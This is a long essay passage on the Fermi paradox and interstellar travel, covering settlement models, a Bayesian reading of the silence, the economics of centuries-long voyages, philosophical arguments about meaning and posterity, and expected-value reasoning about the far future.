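Hart concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy. He therefore expected our descendants to occupy most of its habitable planets, which is almost the opposite of what the distance argument suggests.

### The time needed to cross the Galaxy

Hart's speed of 0.1c would be hard to reach, but his argument works at much lower speeds. A ship at 0.01c would cross the Galaxy in 10 million years, about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age of roughly 10 billion years.

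Settlers would stop on the way. If each hop covered 10 light-years, the crossing would take 10,000 hops of 1,000 years each. If every new settlement spent 5,000 years building up its industry before launching the next ship, the crossing would take 60 million years. For it to take as long as the Galaxy has existed, each settlement would have to wait about a million years before launching the next ship.

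Other civilisations could also have had a long head start. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) notes that the Galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did on Earth, a typical civilisation would be 2.5 billion years ahead of us.

Slowness therefore doesn't explain the absence of visitors. Nor does their absence support the modest claim that interstellar travel is impractical for centuries, because a civilisation that needed an extra ten thousand years to build its first starship would still have had plenty of time to get here. It is relevant only to the claim that such travel is impossible for ever. It is evidence about machines as well as living travellers, because robots could have made the trip even if no living creature could survive it.

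### Landis's percolation model

Settlement might begin and then stop. *The Fermi Paradox* (Landis, 1998) models this with percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through porous material. It assumes that ships have a maximum range, so settlers can reach only nearby stars directly. In the model, each settlement soon develops its own culture because messages take years to arrive. A settlement either sends out settlers of its own, with probability P, or never does.

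The outcome depends on whether P is above or below a critical value. If P is below it, every wave of settlement eventually stops at settlements whose inhabitants don't want to expand. If P is above it, settlers fill most of the Galaxy and leave only small gaps. Near the critical value, settled and empty regions can be any size, and Earth could be in an empty one.

The critical value can be roughly estimated from a simple grid in which each star has six neighbours in range. A settlement founded from one of them has five left to settle, so expansion can continue only if 5 × P is more than 1, which means P must be more than 20%. The true threshold on a cubic grid is higher, at about 31%, because different routes often lead to the same star.

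The model shows that the Galaxy could contain many settlements and still have large gaps. Its weakness is the assumption that a settlement's choice about whether to expand is permanent. Hart's objection applies too, since a culture with no interest in expanding may change its mind in a thousand years, or a new culture may replace it.

### Moving stars and settlements that die

The stars in Landis's model also stay still, whereas real stars drift past one another. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) added this motion by simulating boxes of 10,000 settleable star systems, each of which could send a probe to an unsettled system that came within range. The "Aurora effect", named after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel, is the idea that good worlds may be hard to find, so only some systems are worth settling.

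The motion of stars makes it very hard for settlement of the Galaxy to stall. The fastest stars move at about 100 km/s and would carry their settlements across the Galaxy in 300 million years, no matter how slow the ships were or how short their range. Even with ships at 30 km/s, less than twice Voyager 1's speed, settlers would fill the Galaxy within about a billion years.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues then let settlements die out. After a long time, births and deaths balance:

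- share of settleable systems that are settled = 1 − (years between chances to found a new settlement ÷ years a settlement lasts)

The share of suitable systems that are settled falls to zero if settlements die before they can found another, and approaches 100% if they last much longer than that.

In one intermediate case, ships have a range of 10 light-years, 3% of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years. Another suitable system drifts into range about once every 460,000 years, but about a quarter of systems already have one in range, which cuts the average time between chances to settle one to about 350,000 years. By the formula, about 65% of suitable systems would be settled at any time, but any one of them would still have about a 10% chance of having been empty for the past million years.

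The simulations also produced clusters where several suitable systems happened to lie close together. Whenever the settlement in one system collapsed, settlers from another replaced it, while the space around the cluster stayed empty. In one such run, a given system had an 89% chance of having gone a million years without settlers.

A million years is a short time in Earth's history. If the 89% applied independently to each million years, the chance of going 100 million years without settlers would be about 1 in 100,000. The model therefore explains why nobody is here now much better than it explains why nobody ever came. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues reply that somebody may have come. A settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended 4 billion years ago would almost certainly have left no trace in the rocks. Travellers might also find the Earth unsuitable, or avoid planets that already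 have life.

The absence of visitors might also mean that interstellar travel is impractical. Stephen Ashworth estimates that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 0.05c would need 6.9 × 10^24 joules, about six years' energy for a civilisation of 900 billion people spread across a planetary system. That requirement might deter every civilisation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that automation weakens this explanation, because a small probe would take few resources if machines could build and repair themselves. It is then harder to explain why no old civilisation has sent even a few quiet probes than why none has built an empire.

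### Technology that levels off

In *A Less Terrifying Universe*, Corbet (2025) proposes a deliberately dull explanation called "mundanity". It assumes that the Galaxy has a moderate number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, and that technology everywhere levels off somewhat above ours. In this scenario, nobody builds giant structures around stars or runs a powerful beacon for millions of years. Civilisations might send out self-replicating probes, but they would lose interest after meeting about 100 others at much the same level. They might also fear that their own probes would become dangerous.

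Corbet calculates that a civilisation whose probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light would meet its hundredth neighbour after 1.85 million years, about 1,800 light-years from home. By then it would have explored roughly 0.1% of the Galaxy.

Boredom after exploring 0.1% of the Galaxy does not explain why we see no probes. If 100,000 civilisations each explored that much, the Earth would lie within reach of about 100 of them. Even if only one in a hundred sent probes, each star system would still fall within one explored region on average. Corbet adds that the Earth would be of little interest to them, but they would have to send a probe here, or near enough to look, to find that out. Corbet also considers the possibility that civilisations pick up one another's stray radio signals first and never send probes, which would explain the absence better.

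Corbet calls the need for every civilisation to stop exploring perhaps the weakest link in the argument. The evidence for a technological plateau is also thin. It includes studies that find new papers and patents less disruptive than older ones, slower improvement in computer chips, and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979. Forethought, however, forecasts a century of progress in a decade. Even a plateau would not make the stars unreachable, since Corbet thinks near-future technology may be enough to get to the nearest ones, slowly and with great difficulty.

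### Short-lived civilisations

Civilisations may die before they spread. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume that a million Earth-like planets each produce one technological civilisation during 5 billion years of habitability. A new civilisation would then appear every 5,000 years on average. If ours is the only one now, the typical civilisation can last no more than about 5,000 years.

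That limit applies to civilisations that exist at the same time, but a visit can leave evidence long after the visitors' civilisation has gone. On the same assumptions, hundreds of thousands of civilisations would have come before ours, and any of them could have launched a self-replicating probe or founded settlements that outlived it. The short lives of civilisations are therefore a good explanation for the lack of radio signals, but they explain the lack of visitors only if almost all civilisations end before launching anything that can spread.

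### The rarity of civilisations

The simplest explanation for the absence of visitors is that hardly any civilisations existed that could have come. People who find this implausible often rely on the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate how many detectable civilisations the Galaxy has now. It multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those planets that go on to develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation remains detectable. Plausible guesses for these factors often give thousands or millions of civilisations.

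Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that it is a mistake to estimate the number of civilisations from a single guess for each factor. Their example multiplies nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation at each star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10^43. But if the factors are drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several low values can easily occur together.

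The real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how readily life begins. Nobody knows the chemical steps, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that estimates of their rate could reasonably differ by a factor of 10^200. Using ranges for all seven factors, they calculate an average of 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy, but a 52% chance that we are alone in it and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

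Those probabilities depend on judgement, particularly about the origin of life. Even when Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, they found a 41% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a 52% probability that we are the only civilisation in the Galaxy. Listening to 1,000 stars and hearing nothing raises this only to 53%. The absence of settlers raises it to 99.6%, but that calculation assumes that civilisations can settle the Galaxy, which is in dispute here.

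Radio silence is weak evidence because people have listened for only about 65 years and could detect most signals only from nearby. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled the chance that a signal would have reached us in that time. Even with many habitable planets, the median chance across their scenarios was under 42%. It was under 6% if life elsewhere usually takes about as long to develop technology as it did here.

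Zuckerman (2026) estimates in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* that 2 million old, Sun-like stars have passed within 100 light-years of us in the past 2 billion years. Throughout that time, oxygen in the air would have shown distant astronomers that the Earth had life, and a probe travelling at 0.01c could have made the trip in 10,000 years. Since we know of no such probe, Zuckerman calculates that the Galaxy has at most about 10,000 curious civilisations now, if every one of them would have sent a probe. This limit also assumes that the trip is possible and that we would have noticed the probe.

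### A Bayesian comparison

Bayes's rule gives a way to work out how much the silence should raise belief that interstellar travel is impracticable for everyone, machines included, for ever. If that claim is true, we should certainly see no visitors. If it is false, we could still see none for two reasons. Either no earlier civilisation arose in the Galaxy, which has probability r, or some did but left nothing we would have noticed, which has probability s. The second case includes Landis's gaps, dead settlements, boredom and the zoo hypothesis. The silence multiplies the odds of impracticability by:

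- 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r) × s)

The table shows the result for someone who starts with a 20% belief in impracticability.

| Chance that no earlier civilisation arose (r) | Belief afterwards if s = 0 | If s = 10% | If s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 70% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% | 57% | 31% |
| 40% | 38% | 35% | 26% |
| 90% | 22% | 22% | 21% |

The silence is strong evidence only if we are almost sure that civilisations are common and that we would have noticed them. The 40% row is closest to the estimates of Sandberg and colleagues. They give a 52% chance that no other civilisation exists in the Galaxy now. The chance that none ever did is lower, because earlier civilisations may have died out, but it is still at least about 38%. That is their estimate of the chance that we are alone in the observable universe, in which case life is so rare that the Galaxy almost certainly never produced another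 civilisation.

In that row, belief that interstellar travel is impractical rises from 20% to between 26% and 38%. The starting figure affects the result as much as the absence of visitors does. Known physics permits slow probes, which is a reason to start lower. Someone who started at 5% would end at about 10% with s at 10%.

Sandberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. When evidence suggests that a product of several factors is small, the estimate of the most uncertain factor should fall the most, and here that factor is the origin of life. They therefore consider the silence only very weak evidence that interstellar travel is impossible. This could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps that led to us to less than seven orders of magnitude.

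Crawford points out that we would not be here if aliens had taken over the Earth long ago. This weakens the evidence a little, because any species that evolves on its own planet will find that nobody settled it first, whether or not starships are common elsewhere. It does not explain the absence of probes on the Moon or among the asteroids, since such probes would not have prevented our evolution.

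### Observations that would shift the balance

Finding an alien probe in the solar system would refute the claim that interstellar travel is impractical. Hardly anyone has looked for one, even on the Moon and Mars. If a thorough search found nothing, it would be less likely that we had missed past visitors, which would slightly strengthen the case that nobody can travel between stars.

Finding that life had begun independently on another planet would have a larger effect, opposite to the one most people expect. It would make civilisations more likely to be common, and their absence harder to explain. If it cut r from 40% to 10%, the belief in the table's middle column would rise from 35% to 57%. The economist Robin Hanson makes the general point in *The Great Filter* that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects probably are, because some later step must then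 stop nearly everyone. That step could be self-destruction instead of the difficulty of travel. Planned space telescopes, such as NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, will look for signs of life in the atmospheres of nearby planets.

A signal from an old civilisation nearby would be even stronger evidence, because it would show that at least one civilisation had lasted long enough to travel here but had not come.

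Crawford suggests looking for industrial dust. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks out of its planetary system. Some would drift into ours and settle in the soil of the Moon, where a careful search might find grains of unusual alloys. Even aliens who were hiding from us could probably not prevent this. A large number of such grains would show that spacefaring civilisations had been common. The two main explanations for the lack of visitors would then be that these civilisations could not travel between stars or that they chose not to. Crawford thinks we may eventually have to send interstellar probes to find out whether nearby planets with life have hidden civilisations.

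## Economic and philosophical arguments about motive

Civilisations that could travel between the stars might still choose to stay at home. One possible reason is premise 4 of the distance argument, that a journey is pointless if the people who make it never see its end. "Pointless" could mean that the voyage doesn't benefit the people who fund it, that it doesn't benefit the people who go, or that its outcome isn't worth having, no matter who benefits. The premise is most plausible in the first sense.

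### The return an investor would need

An investor compares a project with what the same money could earn elsewhere. At 3% a year after inflation, money invested for 400 years grows by a factor of 1.03^400, or about 136,000. A voyage that pays off after 400 years must therefore return about 136,000 times its cost to match that investment. A ship that cost $1 billion would have to bring in about $136 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year.

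The next table gives the return required at different discount rates, as a multiple of the outlay. A probe travelling at 0.1c would take about 47 years to reach Proxima Centauri and get its first data back to Earth.

| Discount rate | Payoff after 47 years | Payoff after 400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 54 |
| 3% | 4 | 136,000 |
| 5% | 10 | 300 million |

A 47-year wait is no longer than some ordinary investments, such as planting trees for timber, but over 400 years the discount rate matters more than almost any feature of the ship.

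Money might not earn 3% a year for four centuries. A fund can't outgrow the economy forever, and Murphy's heat limit suggests that the economy's energy use, at least, must level off. If money earned 3% a year for the first century and 0.5% for the next three, the required return would fall from 136,000 times the outlay to 86 times.

It would be hard to earn a return on interstellar travel by trading goods. Bringing one kilogram of cargo to 0.1c takes at least 125 million kilowatt-hours. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost about $6 million, far more than a kilogram of gold is worth. Information is a better export, because it weighs nothing and travels at the speed of light. But scientific knowledge usually becomes public, so the people who paid for it capture only a small part of its value.

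The interest rate measures what the money could earn if invested elsewhere, not how much the lives of future people matter. Someone who cared as much about a settler in the year 2426 as about a neighbour could still decide to invest the money first and build the ship later.

### Whose clock sets the interest

Time dilation does not help an investor in interstellar trade, even though less time passes on a fast ship than on Earth. The economist Paul Krugman worked out why in 1978, in a paper he called "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject". In the published version, *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, Krugman (2010) imagines a merchant on the planet Trantor who ships goods to Earth, exchanges them for Earth goods and sells those at home.

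The merchant could have bought a bond on Trantor instead. It would earn interest for the length of the trip as measured by Trantor's clocks, not the ship's, so the cargo has to earn more than the bond would over that period. If the round trip takes 400 years on Trantor at 0.99c, the merchant ages only 56 years. At 3% interest, the bond would grow about fivefold in 56 years, but it grows 136,000-fold in 400.

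The same holds for a merchant who settles permanently on Earth. The merchant could bring a Trantorian bond instead of cargo and sell it to someone travelling to Trantor. The buyer would pay for all the interest the bond will have earned by the time they arrive.

Krugman's argument also shows that the real obstacle to investing in a 400-year voyage is the interest, not the investor's death. Someone who owned a share could sell it after 20 years to a younger person, who could later sell it to someone else. None of them would need to see the ship arrive, as long as the share's price rose fast enough. But interest would accumulate for the whole voyage, however many owners the share had.

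The first voyage would not meet the conditions for such a market. Krugman assumes that goods and people travel in both directions and that investors can forecast prices perfectly over indefinite periods. A ship bound for an empty star system would have no trading partner there, and nobody knows what its discoveries would be worth. Its sponsors would forgo just as much interest on their money as investors in a trading voyage, and would have far more trouble selling their shares.

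### Paying for projects that last centuries

Stross doubts that any existing institution could manage such a venture. He told Beckstead that today's institutions do not work well for unprecedented projects that take decades or centuries to pay off. He thinks most people who want to settle space have ideological rather than economic motives. With enough different ideologies, somebody might try it despite the cost. But people with other convictions, such as a belief that nature is sacred, might stop an optimistic minority from going.

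Some institutions and projects have lasted long enough. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?*, collects examples:

- The Foreign & Colonial Investment Trust had been running for 150 years.
- The Tower of Pisa took 199 years to build.
- The universities of Oxford and Bologna have operated for nearly a millennium.
- Successive dynasties built and repaired the Great Wall of China over about 2,000 years.
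- The family tree of Confucius has a continuous record of 2,500 years.

A performance of John Cage's organ piece *As Slow as Possible* began in a German church in 2001 and should end in 2640. At 639 years, it will last about one and a half times as long as a voyage to Proxima Centauri at 1% of the speed of light.

These cases show that people can keep a project going for centuries, but they include only projects that lasted. Most also rewarded people along the way. Universities teach students, investment trusts pay dividends, and a half-finished wall can still keep out some invaders. Haqq-Misra also lists Angkor Wat in Cambodia at 400 years, but that is roughly how long kings kept building temples in the surrounding city. Angkor Wat itself took only a few decades, so the king who ordered it could hope to see it finished.

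Haqq-Misra admits that few if any projects have lasted more than 1,000 years and produced new knowledge, rather than buildings or traditions. He thinks settling space would require "deep altruism", the selfless pursuit of knowledge to benefit people in the distant future. Its opposite is "deep egoism", long-term investment to benefit oneself, one's relatives and one's descendants. He expects egoism to drive much of the near-term space economy, including asteroid mining, but doubts that it could sustain settlement for millennia, because backers may leave when the returns stop. He suggests research grants that last for decades, crowdfunding, and foundations that plan from the start for the next generation to take over.

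An interstellar voyage might require less patience from its sponsors than building a cathedral did, because they would pay most of the cost before launch. After that, a robotic mission mainly needs people to receive its signals. An endowment of $200 million that earned 3% a year after inflation could pay $6 million a year, about what NASA spends on the two Voyagers, for as long as it kept earning that return. Keeping sponsors interested during the decades of development is harder, and Orion and Starshot both lost their support at that stage.

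### Control over distant settlements

Governments have often paid for settlements on Earth in the hope of revenue, raw materials or power. They would have great difficulty collecting any of these across interstellar distances. If a settlement at Proxima broke an agreement, Earth would learn of it 4.25 years later. A fleet sent immediately would arrive about 47 years after the breach at 0.1c, or about 430 years after it at 0.01c. Freitas considered an empire virtually impossible at such speeds and quoted a science fiction writer's remark that a punitive expedition would punish the offenders' grandchildren.

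The law is another obstacle. Haqq-Misra notes in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) that the Outer Space Treaty limits states' territorial expansion into space but also requires them to oversee private missions. A government could therefore be responsible for a settlement it could not own or reach.

This removes most of the motive for a state that wants taxes or obedience. Such a state might prefer to send machines to gather resources and ship them home instead of founding a settlement, but shipping them would cost as much as shipping any other cargo. A state might also fear that an independent settlement would one day become dangerous.

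Other motives for expansion don't depend on the home planet keeping control. In *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a speculative paper about alien civilisations, Borisenko (2026) argues that a home planet would lose control almost as soon as expansion began, and would know this before its first mission. Borisenko thinks a civilisation might expand anyway, so that a single disaster would not threaten everyone or so that cultures that cannot share a planet could live apart. A group that wants to live by its own rules has a reason to leave precisely because the home planet could not control it.

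The claim that nobody could control a distant settlement may also be too strong. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) accepts that punishment across light-years would fail, and proposes that every departing craft carry an AI system powerful enough to overrule the settlers. The system would have orders to enforce a short list of rules and to put a copy of itself on any craft the settlers launch. It could also hold settlers to their contracts with people elsewhere, and perhaps collect taxes for shared purposes.

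If that worked, a sponsor could enforce a debt on a settlement, but would still have to wait centuries for payment, and the settlement would have little worth sending. The system might also lock in bad rules or have the same fault everywhere. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcer would stick to its narrow task, and nobody can yet give any.

### The traveller's reasons

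Travellers could in theory benefit from the same interest that disadvantages sponsors. In Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008), the economist Tyler Cowen imagines leaving a penny in a savings account, taking a very fast spaceflight and coming home a billionaire. At 3% interest, a penny takes 857 years to become a billion dollars. A traveller moving at 0.9999c would age only 12 years in that time.

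Accelerating just the traveller's body to that speed would take about as much energy as the world uses in nine months. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, this would cost $6 trillion, and the bank would also have to survive for 857 years.

A more ordinary traveller might want to see another world. Premise 4 is no objection to a crew travelling at 0.1c, because its members could live to arrive. On a ship that takes 425 years, the people who board never arrive, so they need a reason to value the voyage itself. They might want to live in a small community of like-minded people, or to start something that their descendants will complete. These reasons can satisfy volunteers, but people born aboard could still complain that they never agreed to go.

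A person whose only aim is to stand on a planet orbiting another star has no reason to board the slow ship. This claim is narrower than premise 4, because people seldom judge a life only by where it ends.

### Nagel on small size and short lives

Premise 4 is persuasive partly because of a feeling that nothing such small and short-lived beings do can matter on the scale of the stars. The philosopher Thomas Nagel examined this feeling in his 1971 essay "The Absurd". He quickly dismissed the usual arguments for it, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) reconstructs.

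Some argue that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replied that if so, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. Anyone who claims that our actions won't matter then must already have decided whether they matter at all.

Nagel rejected the argument that life is pointless because it is short. If a life of 70 years is absurd, he said, the same life stretched over eternity would be infinitely absurd. The argument from size fails in the same way, since it is hard to see why filling the universe would make a person's life more meaningful.

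People also complain that everything we do is for the sake of something else, in a chain that ends in death. Nagel answered that many chains of reasons end within life. Nobody needs a further purpose to justify taking an aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from touching a hot stove.

On a voyage lasting centuries, a doctor who cured a sick child in the 200th year would have done something worthwhile even if the ship never arrived. The 80-year human lifespan is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't make the voyage meaningless. If it did, a species that lived for 80,000 years would face the same objection to longer trips.

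Nagel's reply also counts against some enthusiasts for space travel. If being small does not make our lives meaningless, spreading across the Galaxy would not give them a meaning they now lack. His reply removes an objection to interstellar exploration, but it does not show that anyone has a good reason to go.

Nagel did think human life was absurd, but for a different reason. He argued that we can't help taking our lives seriously, yet we can always step back and doubt whether anything justifies that seriousness. This would be as true on a starship as it is on Earth.

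### Kahane on cosmic significance

The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane agrees that size does not affect value. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), he quotes Bertrand Russell's observation that "Sir Isaac Newton was very much smaller than a hippopotamus". A pain is equally bad whatever the size of the universe and wherever in it the pain occurs, so it would be as bad on a planet orbiting Proxima as on Earth.

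But Kahane thinks there is a real question about significance, which he distinguishes from value. Something is significant if it has enough value to deserve attention, and how much attention it deserves depends on what else of value there is. A stain on your suit may matter on an ordinary day but not when you have just witnessed a tragedy. Empty space and lifeless stars have little or no value, so even when we consider the whole universe, only other beings whose lives matter could compete with us for attention.

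Our significance therefore depends on whether we are alone. If we are, the Earth may hold nearly everything of value in the universe, and that value might be lost if we went extinct. If there are millions of other civilisations, we are far less important. Neither possibility is remote, according to the estimates of Sandberg and colleagues.

Either a voyage or a good telescope could help to settle the question. Kahane (2016) returned to the subject in *Anybody Out There?* after astronomers discovered Proxima b, a planet orbiting the star nearest the Sun.

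Kahane's argument does not imply that we must reach the stars to be significant, because he rejects the idea that significance requires a lasting mark on the cosmos. A supernova affects a vast region but has no significance if it makes no difference to anything of value. Nor would extinction cancel the value of lives already lived. He does think it would be better for humanity to last longer, and that if we are alone, we have a great responsibility to avoid disaster. Settling another star system might be one way to do that, and making the Earth safer is another.

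By contrast, he concludes that hardly any individual is significant even on the scale of the Earth, because each of us is one of more than seven billion people alive and of many billions more across history. A sponsor who paid for a starship in the hope of becoming cosmically important would probably be disappointed, because if the settlement flourished, the sponsor would be one person among an even larger number.

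### Scheffler on the people who live after us

Premise 4 also claims that people have no reason to pursue goals they will not live to see. The New York University philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of ordinary life shows otherwise. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death, because he does not believe in a traditional afterlife.

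The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after we die. Hardly anyone would be indifferent, although the disaster would not shorten their own life or cause them any pain. Many projects would lose their appeal. A cancer researcher, for example, might see no reason to continue, because a cure could be decades away and would help people only until the asteroid struck.

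People unsurprisingly abandon a goal they know to be impossible, but Scheffler is more interested in what the example reveals about normal life. Cancer researchers work cheerfully today although they expect to die before anyone finds a cure. To do so, they need to believe that somebody will eventually find one.

In the asteroid case, everyone's family and friends die too, which might explain the whole reaction. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile but no one has to die early. The characters sink into apathy, and even food, music and sex lose much of their appeal. If real people would react at all similarly, then in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. We carry on with our work knowing that everyone now alive will die, but we might not if no one were going to replace us.

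One objection is that the last generation would worry only about growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies that people would still see the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if robots could provide all the care they needed.

Scheffler's evidence is weak because it consists of a novel and his own guesses about how people would react. Some might adapt by giving more time to friendship and other things that do not depend on posterity. His examples also directly support only the claim that people would lose confidence in their activities, which he distinguishes from the activities actually losing value. But premise 4 fails even if he exaggerates the despair, because some worthwhile projects, including many in medical research, finish after the people who started them have died.

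A voyage of centuries is similar to cancer research in this respect. But people who work on a cure expect it to benefit a society much like their own, while the people who reach Proxima after 425 years might have little in common with those who launched the ship. Scheffler says that part of what we want is a personal connection to the future, so that it seems like "a party one had to leave early". Families, nations and traditions provide that connection. A ship could carry traditions too, though they would change on the way.

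People in the middle of the voyage would have no hope of arriving, but they would have ancestors and descendants like everyone else. If they learned that the brakes would fail and destroy the ship a century after their deaths, they would be in much the same position as the people in Scheffler's asteroid case, even though humanity would continue on Earth. A generation ship therefore has to offer its passengers a credible future for their descendants, as well as enough food and air.

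Scheffler doubts that other kinds of successor would be as good. He thinks a new intelligent species that replaced us might give us some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours. On this view, a probe carrying only machines would satisfy less of the motive than a ship carrying people. It is less clear how well digital copies of human minds would satisfy it.

Scheffler's argument gives people a reason to care that humanity continues, but not to prefer that it continue around another star. We also seem to need a long future, but not an endless one. Audiences laugh when a boy in the film *Annie Hall* refuses to do his homework because the universe will end in billions of years. Scheffler suspects that we do not know how to fit such periods into our thinking about what matters. Four centuries, about the time since Shakespeare, is easier to imagine.

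### Descendants beyond any contact

A sponsor of a voyage to Proxima could hope that later generations on Earth would hear from the settlers. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) considers settlements in other galaxies that could never send news home because the universe is expanding. The expansion is accelerating, so even light that leaves here today can reach only galaxies now within about 16.6 billion light-years.

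Olson treats this distance as a budget. A craft moving at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v of the budget to reach a galaxy at distance R, and a signal home uses up a further R. The farthest settlement that can still report back therefore lies at:

- R = 16.6 billion light-years × v ÷ (1 + v)

Without a signal, a craft travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light can eventually reach 16.6 billion light-years × v. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the final civilisation that can never contact home is 1 − 1/(1 + v)³. This share is 25% at 0.1c and 50% at 0.26c, and it approaches seven-eighths as the craft nears the speed of light.

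The limit doesn't affect voyages within our own galaxy, because gravity holds the Milky Way and its neighbours together. It is useful here because the people who stay behind can't benefit from a settlement beyond it. The settlers can't send them goods, taxes, discoveries or even messages.

Whether a distant settlement is worth founding depends on its founders' aims. Olson uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that cares only about its home planet but gathers resources from far away to protect it. This AI would presumably stop expanding once the resources were too far away to help. Expansion would continue if the inhabitants of each new galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next one.

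Olson compares settlers who could never contact us with our great-great-grandchildren. We will probably never meet these descendants, and they can't support us in old age, but many people still want to leave them a better world. They matter to us for their own sake, and the settlers might matter in the same way.

The comparison is good but limited. We share a planet with the people who will raise our great-great-grandchildren, so we have some idea of what will help them. We know far less about a settlement billions of years from now, and could never correct our mistakes there. That is a reason to be cautious about founding one, but it doesn't mean that the settlers' lives would be unimportant. Scheffler's asteroid case supports this, since we are dismayed by an event we will never experience. Founding a settlement whose people would suffer would not be acceptable just because we would never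 hear of it, and their happiness can likewise matter even if we never learn of it.

### Exploration and settlement

These arguments affect exploration and settlement differently. Exploration is a search for knowledge, so it fails if no news gets back to anyone who wants it. A probe that photographed Proxima b perfectly would have explored nothing on our behalf if nobody received the pictures. Settlement can succeed without any report, because people who live well around another star for a million years are no worse off if Earth never hears about them.

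Speed is therefore more important for exploration. At 0.1c, a scientist who was 30 at launch could study the first data at 77. At 0.01c, the data would arrive after about 430 years. People on Earth would have to keep a receiver working and stay interested in the results for that long, and better telescopes or faster probes might answer the questions first. A slow probe might still be worth sending, mainly because it could measure the interstellar medium, as Voyager 1 has done, from its first years.

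Settlement does not require anyone on Earth to keep listening for signals. As insurance against human extinction, it would be most valuable if nobody on Earth survived. But it requires much more at the destination, because a probe has to work for only a few hours during a flyby, while settlers need a lasting home.

### The versions of premise 4 that survive

The general claim that a journey has no point if its makers never see the end is false. Some narrower claims survive:

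- **Profit.** An investor who wants a normal return has no reason to fund a voyage of several centuries, unless interest rates stay very low or someone finds an extraordinarily valuable product.
- **Power.** A government that wants revenue or obedience has little reason to found a settlement light-years away.
- **Arrival.** A person who cares only about reaching the destination has no reason to board a ship that will take longer than a lifetime.
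- **Knowledge.** An exploration mission has no point if nobody will ever receive its results.

Together these claims make a slow voyage less likely, because people funded many of the largest projects in history for profit or power. The claims do not weaken the motives of curiosity, belief and concern for later generations. A person with those motives still has to decide whether a starship is a better use of the money than anything else that would help the same people.

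## Expected-value models of near and far priorities

Premise 5 of the distance argument is that matters beyond the solar system deserve little weight now. Several philosophers have examined such claims by comparing expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, so a small chance of an enormous outcome can outweigh a certain but modest one. In these models, starting to settle the stars a few centuries late makes little difference to what is worth doing today, unless the risk of extinction stays high. Slow ships matter much more, as does the rate at which later disasters undo what people achieve now.

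### Delay and extinction

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives the universe loses while its stars shine on nobody. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and took it to contain about 10^13 stars. If an average star supported 10 billion people, each second of delay in settling them would cost more than 10 trillion lives. The loss would be far greater if the settlers were digital minds:

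- The energy of one star could power about 10^42 computer operations a second.
- A human brain performs about 10^17 a second or fewer, so one star could run 10^25 minds.
- All the stars together could run 10^38 minds, so a century of delay would cost about 10^38 lives.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying to settle space, and that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by decades at most. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total, the same expected loss as raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a delay of 1,000 years matters only as much as a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction.

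Nearly all the value in Bostrom's calculation remains if settlement is merely impractical for centuries, but nearly all of it disappears if settlement is impossible forever. The calculation gives people little reason to rush to build starships, because making extinction even slightly less likely would do more good. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still agree with Queloz that people should work on the Earth's problems first.

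The argument assumes that creating happy lives is good, that creating twice as many is about twice as good, and that a life does not count for much less because it comes later. It also assumes that a civilisation that escapes extinction now will last the full billion years, though something else might destroy it a few centuries later.

### A future on Earth and a future among the stars

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney built two models that allow for such later events. They compare two ways to spend $1 million, one of which is a public health programme in poor countries. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so the money would save about 333 people. At 30 healthy years each, the benchmark is about 10,000 healthy life-years.

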